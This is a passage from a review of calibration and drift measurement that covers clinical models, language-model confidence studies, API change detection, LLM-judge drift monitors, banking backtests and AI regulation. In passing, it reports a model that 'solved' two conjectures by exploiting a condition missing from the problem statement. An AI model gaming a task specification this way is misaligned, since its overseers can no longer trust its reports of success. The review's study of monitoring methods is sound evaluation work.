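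*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of choosing the hold-out group. A simple random sample gives the best data, but asking for consent would probably bias it, since patients who agree differ from those who refuse. Holding out whole hospitals lets each doctor treat all patients alike, but care then depends on where people live. Using volunteers preserves patients' right to choose, but a model retrained on their data may perform poorly for under-represented groups. Chislett and colleagues doubt that even a volunteer's consent justifies withholding a score when doing so could cause serious harm.

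A randomised comparison can also show whether using the model helps patients. In the radiotherapy example, patients with fast-growing tumours whose doctors did not use the model would still receive treatment, and 40% would survive instead of 20%. About 80 such patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which gives some doctors or hospitals access to the model and not others. This design needs more patients, because patients treated in the same place tend to have similar outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues add that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may need recalibration and another trial.

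## Do these measures work for language models?

Measuring calibration requires a probability and an outcome for every case. A language model produces text, so the analyst has to decide where the probability comes from and what counts as a correct answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that most benchmarks already define what counts as correct, because they use multiple-choice questions, short answers or code that has to pass tests. ECE, the Brier score and the AUC apply unchanged when the event is "the answer is correct". Open-ended writing is harder to evaluate, because many texts can be acceptable and researchers have no agreed definition of either confidence or correctness.

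### What can be calibrated

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36. To compare answers of different lengths, analysts often take the nth root of the probability of an n-token answer, which gives 0.95 again in this case. Neither number is the chance that the answer is correct. For example, the model divides its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", which are equally correct.

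Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, because the analyst can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. But many models now write out their reasoning before answering. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had planned to analyse token probabilities in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, but found that written reasoning distorts them. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, it gives C a very high probability as the next token, whether or not C is right.

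The analyst can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model, including those whose providers hide the token probabilities, but the number depends on how the request is worded. Stated confidence can be well calibrated when token probabilities are not, and vice versa.

A third option is to ask the model for a forecast before it attempts a task. *Blind Spots* (2026) does this for tasks in a computer terminal. Each model sees only the instructions and estimates its chance of success five times. The researchers then compare the average estimate with the results of repeated attempts. If a model succeeds in 60% of its attempts at a task, a forecast of 0.6 is exactly right, but its Brier score is still 0.24.

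### Forecasts for 87 open conjectures

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) tested a model's forecasts of its own success in research mathematics. In August 2026 the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on them all until 1 September. The researchers excluded eight problems that turned out to be already solved, three without a clear true-or-false question, and two that the model had answered only by exploiting a condition missing from the problem statement. Of the remaining 87, the model solved nine, with proofs or counterexamples formalised in the proof checker Lean.

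| Stated chance | Problems | Mean stated chance | Predicted solutions | Actual solutions | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 22.05 | 2 | 20.05 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 11.80 | 1 | 10.80 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 12.31 | 3 | 9.31 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 6.60 | 3 | 3.60 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| All | 87 | 0.617 | 53.66 | 9 | 44.66 |

The binned ECE is the total shortfall divided by the number of problems, 44.66/87 = 0.513. The choice of bands made no difference because the model predicted too many solutions in every band, so no errors cancelled. A single band would give the same result, the mean forecast of 61.7% minus the success rate of 10.3%. The ECE is also too large to be explained by noise, since a perfectly calibrated model with these forecasts would have an average ECE of about 0.08.

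The Brier score was 0.351. Stating 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25, and stating the true success rate for every problem would have scored 0.103 × 0.897 = 0.093, although nobody knew that rate in advance. With the five bands, the score can be split into about 0.267 for miscalibration, minus 0.010 for discrimination, plus 0.093 for uncertainty. Almost all of the avoidable penalty therefore came from the size of the stated probabilities. Perfect recalibration would have lowered the score to about 0.083, only slightly better than stating the success rate every time.

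The forecasts were better at ranking the problems, with an AUC of 0.714, and Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the forecasts are useful for choosing which problems to attempt. The model solved four of the 17 problems with a forecast of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. If the forecasts contained no information and the problems were independent, a result at least this favourable would occur about 7% of the time.

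The problems were not independent. One argument settled two of them and another settled three, so the nine solutions rest on about six separate ideas. When the researchers resampled groups of related problems instead of single problems, from a slightly larger set of 92, the 95% interval for the AUC was 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value for random ranking. The paper does not report how much effort the model spent on each problem. If the model worked longer on the problems it had rated highly, that alone could have improved the AUC.

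The model also chose the problems, keeping only those to which it gave at least a 50% chance of success. This selection doesn't account for the miscalibration, because a calibrated forecaster's 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time even if lower forecasts are excluded. But the study provides no evidence about forecasts below 50%. Success was also loosely defined. The paper describes the forecasts as covering one or two focused sessions, while the original list assumed several weeks of work. A forecast of success has a clear meaning only if the tools, budget and stopping rule are fixed.

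### Stated confidence on test questions

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions concerned the movement of objects, a quarter exact arithmetic and a quarter single words from well-known books. The rest had answers that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model chose one of four options and stated the probability that it was correct. One human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each.

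The last column of the table shows the Brier score each would have had by stating its own overall accuracy for every question.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score from always stating its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
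| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare every model with someone who guesses at random and always states 25%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. For some of them this comparison is too harsh, because the Brier score depends on how often the event happens, and a random guesser is right much less often than any of these models. Claude Opus 4.1 falls short of the guesser, but its score is better than it would have been if it had stated 67.3% every time, so its confidence did carry information. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fails both comparisons. By the measure in the last column, the volunteer's confidence was the most informative in the table, though one person cannot represent people in general.

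The paper treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but the score also rewards accuracy and discrimination. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied on it because Gemini was right more often and Claude was better calibrated, with a smoothed calibration error of 0.059 against 0.115. Smaller differences in expected calibration error (ECE) mean little with 200 questions. With ten equal-width bins, a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence was spread evenly over the scale would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance. Repeating the questions three times measures how much a model's answers vary, but not how much the result depends on which questions the researchers wrote.

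Refusals also affect the scores. Some models declined to quote from copyrighted books, and the researchers replaced each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence. These answers receive an average penalty of 0.1875, much less than a confident mistake would.

### Overconfidence depends on difficulty

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on a set of logic problems from the US law-school admission test, where they scored 58.6% on average, but nearly all were underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

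These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built a test called LifeEval that varies only the difficulty. The test gives a model a person's sex and current age, and the model outputs an estimate of their age at death and the probability that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability for any estimate, so the comparison needs no recorded deaths and has no noise from individual outcomes.

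| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Average true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

From the hardest version to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points, but stated confidence rose by only 46. Psychologists have long known of the same pattern in people, which they call the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. A single overconfidence figure therefore depends on the test as much as on the model, and a developer could make the same model look overconfident or underconfident by choosing harder or easier questions. This effect would predict some of the overconfidence in the conjecture study, because open research problems are among the hardest questions there are.

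The five models marketed as reasoning models did much better on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the other six. They also rounded their confidence values less, with 61% being multiples of five, compared with 91% for the other models. The researchers discarded answers they could not parse and kept only questions that every model had answered, which left 86 of the 230 logic problems. They also dropped 54 replies such as "maybe", which themselves expressed uncertainty.

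### Newer models

There is less evidence on newer models, but it also shows that stated confidence doesn't fall when questions get harder. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on an easy chart-reading quiz and a harder set of 41 questions about a folder of financial documents. On the charts, GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time. On the documents, it again stated about 98% but was right only 83% of the time when the folder held just the relevant files, and 79% when it also held irrelevant ones. On the charts, Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident, stating 89.3% and scoring 97.1%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% and scored 84.3%.

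The document results come from a small study by one company. An audit found that several of the study's conclusions depended on the automatic grader, and that two of the 41 questions contradicted their source documents. Such errors change which answers are marked correct, and therefore the calibration error, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 15 points or more.

A model's confidence can also fail to rank its right answers above its wrong ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, tried to identify an author's age from their writing. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers. If a company using such a model sent only low-confidence answers to a human reviewer, the reviewer would be expected to catch no more mistakes than in a random sample of the same size.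 Recalibration could lower the average confidence, but if confidence is unrelated to correctness, adjusting it can't help identify the mistakes. This was one narrow task, and a model that fails on it may rank its answers well on other tasks.

### Why a rate of wrong guesses is not a calibration error

Some benchmarks report how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined. This rate doesn't measure calibration, because the calculation doesn't use the model's stated confidence. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the other 20. It gave wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly, so its rate is 50%. If it stated 75% confidence in each of its 80 answers, it was perfectly calibrated on them, because 60 of the 80 were right. If it stated 99% each time, its ECE on those answers was 0.24, but its rate of wrong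 answers is still 50%.

The "confident wrong" rate in Sánchez's study measures a decision about when to answer, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense class as a behavioural signal of confidence. The rate can matter a great deal to users, but it also depends on how the test treats reluctant answers. With the full folder of documents, Fable 5's rate was only 5.7%. This includes wrong answers the model gave freely, whatever their stated confidence, but excludes those the test forced after the search budget ran out. Forced answers made up 55% of Fable 5's answers, and the wrong ones among them were about 16% of all its answers.

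Developers rarely give users calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The documents for all nine included results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration. The review was meant as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include calibration results, which showed that training on human feedback had made calibration worse.

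### Detecting a change from one token

A calibration result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Companies usually access a language model on a provider's computers through an API, and the provider can change the model or the software around it without notice. Detecting a change by a drop in accuracy is slow and expensive, because someone has to ask the model many questions and grade its answers.

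Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper signal. Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Almost any change to a model's weights moves these numbers slightly, even for a prompt that has nothing to do with the change. The numbers also fluctuate when nothing has changed, because a request's result depends on which other requests the computer is processing and on which machine handles it. The method therefore compares averages:

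1. Send the single letter "x" several times and ask for one token in reply. Record the log probabilities of the top candidates.
2. Repeat this later.
3. For each token, compute its average log probability in each period. The test statistic S is the average absolute difference over all tokens.
4. Pool the responses from both periods, split them at random into two groups of the original size, and recompute S. Repeat this many times.

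The p-value in this permutation test is the share of random splits that give a value at least as large as the real S. For example, if two tokens moved from −0.50 to −0.62 and from −1.20 to −1.10, S would be 0.11. If only one random split in 1,000 gave an S of 0.11 or more, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, adding noise or deleting weights. The method distinguished altered models from originals with an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for asking 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for comparing longer samples of text. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly monitoring with the method would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the text samples.

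They then followed 189 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) every hour for over four months. Instead of using the permutation test, they compared each day's responses with the previous day's and flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three were in models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to stay the same. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and two others did not reply.

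Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 detected changes were real, so the false-alarm rate in actual use is unknown. The strict threshold makes false alarms unlikely but would miss small changes, and comparing neighbouring days would miss a change that a provider introduced gradually. Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities.

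*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that avoids the last restriction. It searches for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it alternates between the two. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and it then gives only one of them. Monitoring 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year.

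### A change is not a loss of quality

Both methods detect that a model has changed, but not whether it has become worse. The first can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which few users would notice. One of the 37 suspected changes it found was probably only a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens into text, since the probabilities had stayed the same. The second method found eight changes. In one of them, according to the provider's public changelog, requests for one Mistral model had been redirected to a different model with about twice as many parameters. That change was far more serious, but it too could have improved the answers.

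However, Chauvin and colleagues cite a case of real losses, when infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's responses and went unnoticed for weeks. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An alarm from a cheap monitor is therefore a good reason to repeat an accuracy or calibration test. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that the model is unchanged, because a provider could, for example, shorten the model's answers without affecting the first token.

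### When the grader drifts

Many companies use a second language model, often called a judge, to grade their product's responses. If the average grade falls from 0.80 to 0.72, either the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter. If the judge changes, the correctness labels also change in any calibration test that relies on it.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two explanations with a fixed set of examples that people graded before monitoring began. The current judge regrades these examples at regular intervals. The examples and the human grades never change, so any change in the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones must come from the judge. The system monitors this gap with one e-process and the product's grades with another. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that stays valid even when it is checked constantly. If the product alarm goes off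 first, the system waits for a set number of responses, called the guard window. It attributes the change to the judge if the judge alarm goes off by the end of that window, and to the product otherwise.

The table shows how often the verdict was correct in simulations with 1,200 responses, a change after the first 300, and a guard window of 50. The judge became stricter by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

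| What changed | Assistant answers, 200 examples | Summaries, 200 examples | Assistant answers, 50 examples | Summaries, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| The product | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 | 40 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| The judge | 60 of 60 | 55 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

With 200 human-labelled examples, the judge regraded one for every five new responses, and with 50, one for every 20. The scheme with 50 examples nearly always detected a problem but misidentified it as a fault in the product, because the judge's stricter grades set off the product alarm hundreds of responses before the judge alarm. A team with too few human-labelled examples could therefore withdraw a product that was working well.

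Li also tested two changes to real judges. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash made most grades slightly more lenient, by 0.07 at most. With 200 examples, the system detected this in all 60 runs on assistant answers and 50 of 60 on summaries, but with 50 examples it did so in only 4 of 60 runs on each. It never attributed the change to the product, partly because the product monitor checks only for falling grades. The second change, a stricter grading prompt, was a harder test. With a guard window of 300 responses, the verdict was "judge" in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in all 120 on summaries. In half of those runs the product had also deteriorated, but the system reports only the judge in such cases, so the team has to repair the judge and then check the product again.

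Common alternatives did worse than the e-process on the same data. When nothing had changed, the e-process raised false alarms in about 3% of runs on both assistant answers and summaries. A z-test on the most recent grades, repeated after every new grade, raised them in 75% of runs on assistant answers and 67% on summaries. Li describes this test as standard industry practice. A carefully tuned Page-Hinkley test had false-alarm rates of 8% on assistant answers and 3% on summaries, but it detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% and 40% of runs, respectively.

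The method depends on a fixed set of examples that resemble the product's current work. If a new judge is stricter only about a kind of response that the set doesn't include, the gap stays the same and the system will attribute the lower scores to the product. The human grades can also go out of date when a company's standards change.

### What providers disclose

In principle, providers could make much of this drift detection unnecessary by stating what they change. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documents and APIs of nine model developers and seven companies that host other developers' models. All nine developers offer names that identify a version, and eight publish release notes. These notes cover new models and prices better than changes to existing models, and only two developers flag changes that matter for safety.

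A model can change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Even when a name refers to one fixed version, published test results may not be tied to a single version. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 uses names for a family of models, so a reader can't tell which dated version produced the results. Anthropic was the only developer that named the exact version it had tested, but some of its results were the highest values from several internal versions.

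None of the nine gives outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests is the one in the published evaluation. Six also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or that contain clauses about competing products that could be used to restrict it. One person scored the documents and a second audited the evidence, so some individual scores are open to dispute. Checking a model's identity is technically possible, at least for hosted models. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, labels each deployed version with a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator who records the code can later confirm that the host is still running an identical copy.

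## What do regulators and safety engineers accept as evidence?

Since the late 1990s, bank supervisors have used a calibration test to help set capital requirements. Every day, a bank with a large trading business forecasts a loss, called its 99% value at risk, that it should exceed on only 1% of days. If losses exceed this forecast too often, the bank has to hold more capital. Few other regulators attach a fixed consequence to a calibration result. Most ask developers to measure performance and keep monitoring it, so someone still has to argue that the measurements are good enough.

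### The Basel backtest

The current rule is in *Internal models approach*, a standard from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors. The Committee's standards take legal effect only where national authorities adopt them. Supervisors count the days on which the loss is larger than the forecast, called exceptions, over 250 trading days (about a year). Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone (formerly yellow), and ten or more in the red zone.

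If the forecasts are correct and the days are independent, the count follows a binomial distribution, as in the coverage tests for prediction intervals. The chance that a correct model leaves the green zone is

1 − Σ_{k=0}^{4} C(250, k) · 0.01^k · 0.99^(250 − k) = 10.8%.

The table extends this to worse models, using probabilities from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

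| True rate of exceptions | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as stated | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with twice the stated rate of exceptions therefore stays green 44% of the time, and one with four times the stated rate does so 2.7% of the time. The Committee's guidance describes the chance of accepting an inaccurate model in the green zone as small, which is true only for very inaccurate models like the second. Testing over 1,000 days would help, because a limit of 15 exceptions would then reject a correct model about 5% of the time and pass one with twice the stated rate about 15% of the time. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and a bank's positions and models can change a lot in that time.

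Because no single cut-off keeps both kinds of error low, the Committee chose graduated penalties. The bank multiplies its modelled capital requirement by 1.50 in the green zone, by 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone and by 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also ban the model. The 1.70 multiplier applies at five exceptions in 250 days, which suggests that the forecasts cover 98% of days instead of 99%. If losses follow a normal distribution, the forecasts would have to be 1.13 times as large to reach 99%, and 1.50 × 1.13 is about 1.70.

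The rule also deals with missing data and with actions taken after a forecast, two problems that make clinical models hard to check. If the bank can't compute the forecast or the result for a day, that day counts as an exception, so missing data can't improve the score. The bank also has to compare each forecast with two results: its actual profit or loss, and the one it would have had if its traders had left the previous day's positions unchanged. The larger of the two exception counts applies. The second comparison tests the forecast without the effects of later trades. A bank can calculate that hypothetical result from market prices, but a hospital can't observe how a treated patient would have fared without treatment.

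The test is much weaker for single trading desks. A desk loses the right to use its own model after more than 12 exceptions to its 99% forecasts. A model that produces exceptions at five times the stated rate would stay within this limit 52% of the time, although it might still exceed a second limit on exceptions to its 97.5% forecasts.

Counting exceptions also ignores their size and timing. Five in one week count the same as five spread over the year, although a cluster suggests the model reacts too slowly to a change in the market. Berkowitz and O'Brien, who studied six large US banks in the late 1990s, found that the banks' forecasts were mostly too cautious but their exceptions tended to cluster. The test does not directly check expected shortfall either, which is the average loss on the worst days and now determines much of the capital requirement.

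### What the rules require of other models

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of what it calls high-risk systems to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and developers must declare that level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse performance data after release. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those that score people's creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

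The FDA, which authorises medical devices in the United States, published more detailed draft guidance in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers set their success criteria before testing, justify them clinically and give a confidence interval with every performance estimate. The test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and the FDA suggests at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. A device that predicts the course of a disease may need a calibration analysis. However, the draft's examples of performance metrics for device labels include AUC, sensitivity and specificity but no measure of calibration.

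The FDA acknowledges in the draft that testing before release may not control every risk, because patients, diseases and data change. It says manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance, but whether they have to submit it depends on the route to market:

- If the manufacturer presents the device as equivalent to one already on sale, the FDA generally does not require the plan.
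- For a new type of device, the FDA may make monitoring a requirement for all devices of that type.
- For the highest-risk devices, monitoring may be a condition of approval.

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the coming year. In August 2026, the FDA was still asking for views on monitoring and other topics for devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

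Britain's medical devices regulator convened an expert group on drift. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) report the group's view that developers must show that a device performs as intended throughout its life, but that regulators lack a unified framework for assessing drift. They propose judging drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. In one of their examples, a software update to mammography equipment tripled the rate at which an AI system recalled women for further tests, although nobody had changed the AI. They also classify a manufacturer's change to a decision threshold as concept drift, even though it doesn't change how the features relate to the outcome. Under this scheme, a report of "concept drift" could therefore mean that either the disease or a setting has changed.

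US bank supervisors loosened their approach to model risk in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. It describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, and adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model if it persistently misses the bank's own performance thresholds. The guidance is not enforceable, though supervisors can act against unsafe practices. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew guidance from 1997 on examining credit-scoring models.

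European rules are more specific about credit models. Under Article 185 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, banks that set their capital using their own estimates of default risk must regularly compare the default rate in each rating grade with the estimate, and investigate if the rate falls outside the expected range. The European Central Bank (ECB) specified a test for this comparison in reporting instructions from 2019. With D defaults among N borrowers, the bank treats the true default probability as if it followed a Beta(D + ½, N − D + ½) distribution and reports the chance that the true probability is below the estimate. For example, if the estimate is 2% for 500 borrowers, the bank expects ten defaults. If 16 default, the chance is only about 4%, which suggests that the estimate is too low.

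The ECB also uses a statistic that compares a model's current AUC with its AUC at development. Xu redrew the mortgage data with a constant calibration slope and computed this statistic for the model retrained every year. During the development period, the statistic's variance was still 87% of its variance in the real data, so most of its movement could occur without a change in the slope.

| Rules | Is calibration named? | Is drift named? | Who sets the limit? |
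|---|---|---|---|
| Basel backtest | No, but exceptions measure it | No | The Committee |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 15 and 72 | No | No | The developer |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Yes, for some devices | Yes | The manufacturer, with clinical reasons |
| US model risk guidance | Only recalibration, as a remedy | No, but it covers deterioration | The bank |
| EU capital regulation, Article 185 | No, but it requires the comparison | No | The regulation leaves the "expected range" open |

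A fixed limit works in the Basel test because every bank forecasts the same quantity and learns the outcome the next day. No single limit would suit both a model that recommends a blood test and one that recommends surgery. But a developer who sets the limit may choose one the model can easily meet, and may also choose a favourable metric from the 82 major calibration metrics that Lane counts. A regulator can reduce this freedom without setting the same limit for every model by requiring developers to commit to the metric, the limit and the reasons for both before they see the results.

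### An assurance case for one model

Safety engineers set out such reasons in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Industries such as nuclear power, railways and defence have used assurance cases for decades. Engineers divide the main claim into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence, such as a test result or an inspection. They also explain why the evidence supports the claim and which assumptions the argument needs, so that someone who doubts the conclusion can point to the step that seems weak.

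The hospital's model B gives one group of patients a 30% risk of death within thirty days. We assume the hospital can tolerate a true risk of up to 35% in this group, but that a risk of 40% would call for different care. The top claim is that the true risk is below 35% at release and that, if it later rises to 40%, the hospital has about a 90% chance of ceasing to rely on the prediction within about four months. The invented case below supports this claim in four steps.

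| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The true risk is below 35% at release | 240 deaths among 800 test patients, for a 95% upper limit of 32.7% | The test patients are representative of those the hospital will admit |
| 2. The hospital learns each outcome within thirty days | A comparison of hospital records with the death register | Deaths after discharge will continue to reach the records on time |
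| 3. The monitor detects a rise to 40% | A monthly check of 100 patients, with an alarm at 40 or more deaths and a 54% chance of detection each month | The rise is lasting, and treatment prompted by the model does not hide it |
| 4. The hospital acts on an alarm | A written plan, a named person in charge and a rehearsal | Staff follow the plan when the alarm is real |

The 90% comes from the third step, since the chance that three monthly checks all miss the rise is 0.46³, or about 10%. The fourth month is spent waiting for the last patients' outcomes. By then, the hospital may have given 400 patients a prediction of 30% when their true risk was 40%. Either the case must include a reason why that is acceptable, or the hospital needs a more sensitive monitor and will have to accept more false alarms.

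False alarms already threaten the fourth step. The monthly check, which also sounds an alarm at 20 or fewer deaths, gives a false alarm about every 27 months. If the risk rises only once in ten years, roughly four out of five alarms will be false, and staff may stop taking them seriously. A rehearsal tests whether staff know the plan, but it can't show how they will react after several false alarms.

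The planned response to an alarm also has to be feasible. If the hospital plans to recalibrate the model, it needs recent outcome data and something to use in the meantime. For some AI-enabled devices, a manufacturer can agree with the FDA on certain updates in advance, in a predetermined change control plan.

Doubts about the steps also add up. If the hospital is 95% sure of each of the four, it can conclude only that the probability of all four holding is at least 80%. Multiplying the probabilities would give 81%, but that assumes the steps fail independently. A new records system could both change the features the model receives and delay the death records, which would undermine the first three steps at once.

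None of the steps predicts that the model will stay calibrated, so the case relies on the hospital to notice and respond if it doesn't. This works for errors that build up over many patients, but it would be no use for a system whose first failure could kill hundreds of people.

### The limits of testing

Aviation authorities expect a flight-control system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. In 1993, two papers argued that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate this for software. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed how long the tests would have to run. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one copy of the software, or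 342 years for a thousand copies running at once.

Building several versions of the software and using the majority output does not avoid the problem. Three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours would rarely fail together if their failures were independent, but different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as before.

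Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. Suppose an assessor starts with no view about the failure rate and treats all values as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is

t / (t + s).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. To claim much more, an assessor must already have strong beliefs about the system's reliability. Littlewood and Strigini found that other evidence, such as a careful development process, could not justify beliefs that strong, because nobody had measured how much such a process lowers the failure rate.

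Later engineers have replied that many systems don't need such extreme reliability. Showing that a failure rate is below one in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is often practical. Most claims about calibration are more modest, such as a claim that the true risk is below 35%. Littlewood and Strigini did not dispute that testing can support modest claims.

Testers can also concentrate on dangerous situations. Suppose one case in 10,000 is dangerous and the system can fail only in those cases. If it passes 3,000 tests in dangerous situations, its failure rate there is below one in 1,000, so its overall failure rate is below one in ten million. This approach requires far fewer tests, but it assumes that the testers know every kind of dangerous situation and how often each occurs. If dangerous cases become ten times as common, the limit on the overall failure rate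 rises tenfold. Monitoring the inputs can reveal this change before any failure.

Engineers can also add a guard, a second system simple enough for them to analyse completely. It might stop a robot whenever a sensor detects an edge, whatever the learned model predicts. Littlewood and Rushby showed in 2012 that the chance of both systems failing on the same case is at most the main system's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the guard contains any fault. If tests show that the model fails in fewer than one in 1,000 cases, and engineers are 99% sure that the guard is faultless, the chance of both failing is below one in 100,000. The engineers still have to justify the 99% and check that their doubts about the two systems don't share a cause, such as a misunderstanding of the environment.

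This kind of analysis is harder for the learned model itself. Valentin argues that engineers can derive the calibration of a classical tracking filter mathematically, but that only testing can support a calibration claim for a learned model. The difference is smaller in practice, because the derivation is only as accurate as its assumptions about the world. In Valentin's own robot experiment, the classical filter's motion model omitted a steady drift. Both kinds of system therefore need testing under real conditions.

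Valentin also notes that no finite sample can show that every forecast matches the true probabilities for its case. The assurance case for model B therefore covers only a group average, which is enough to decide how many intensive-care beds to keep free but not whether to operate on one patient.
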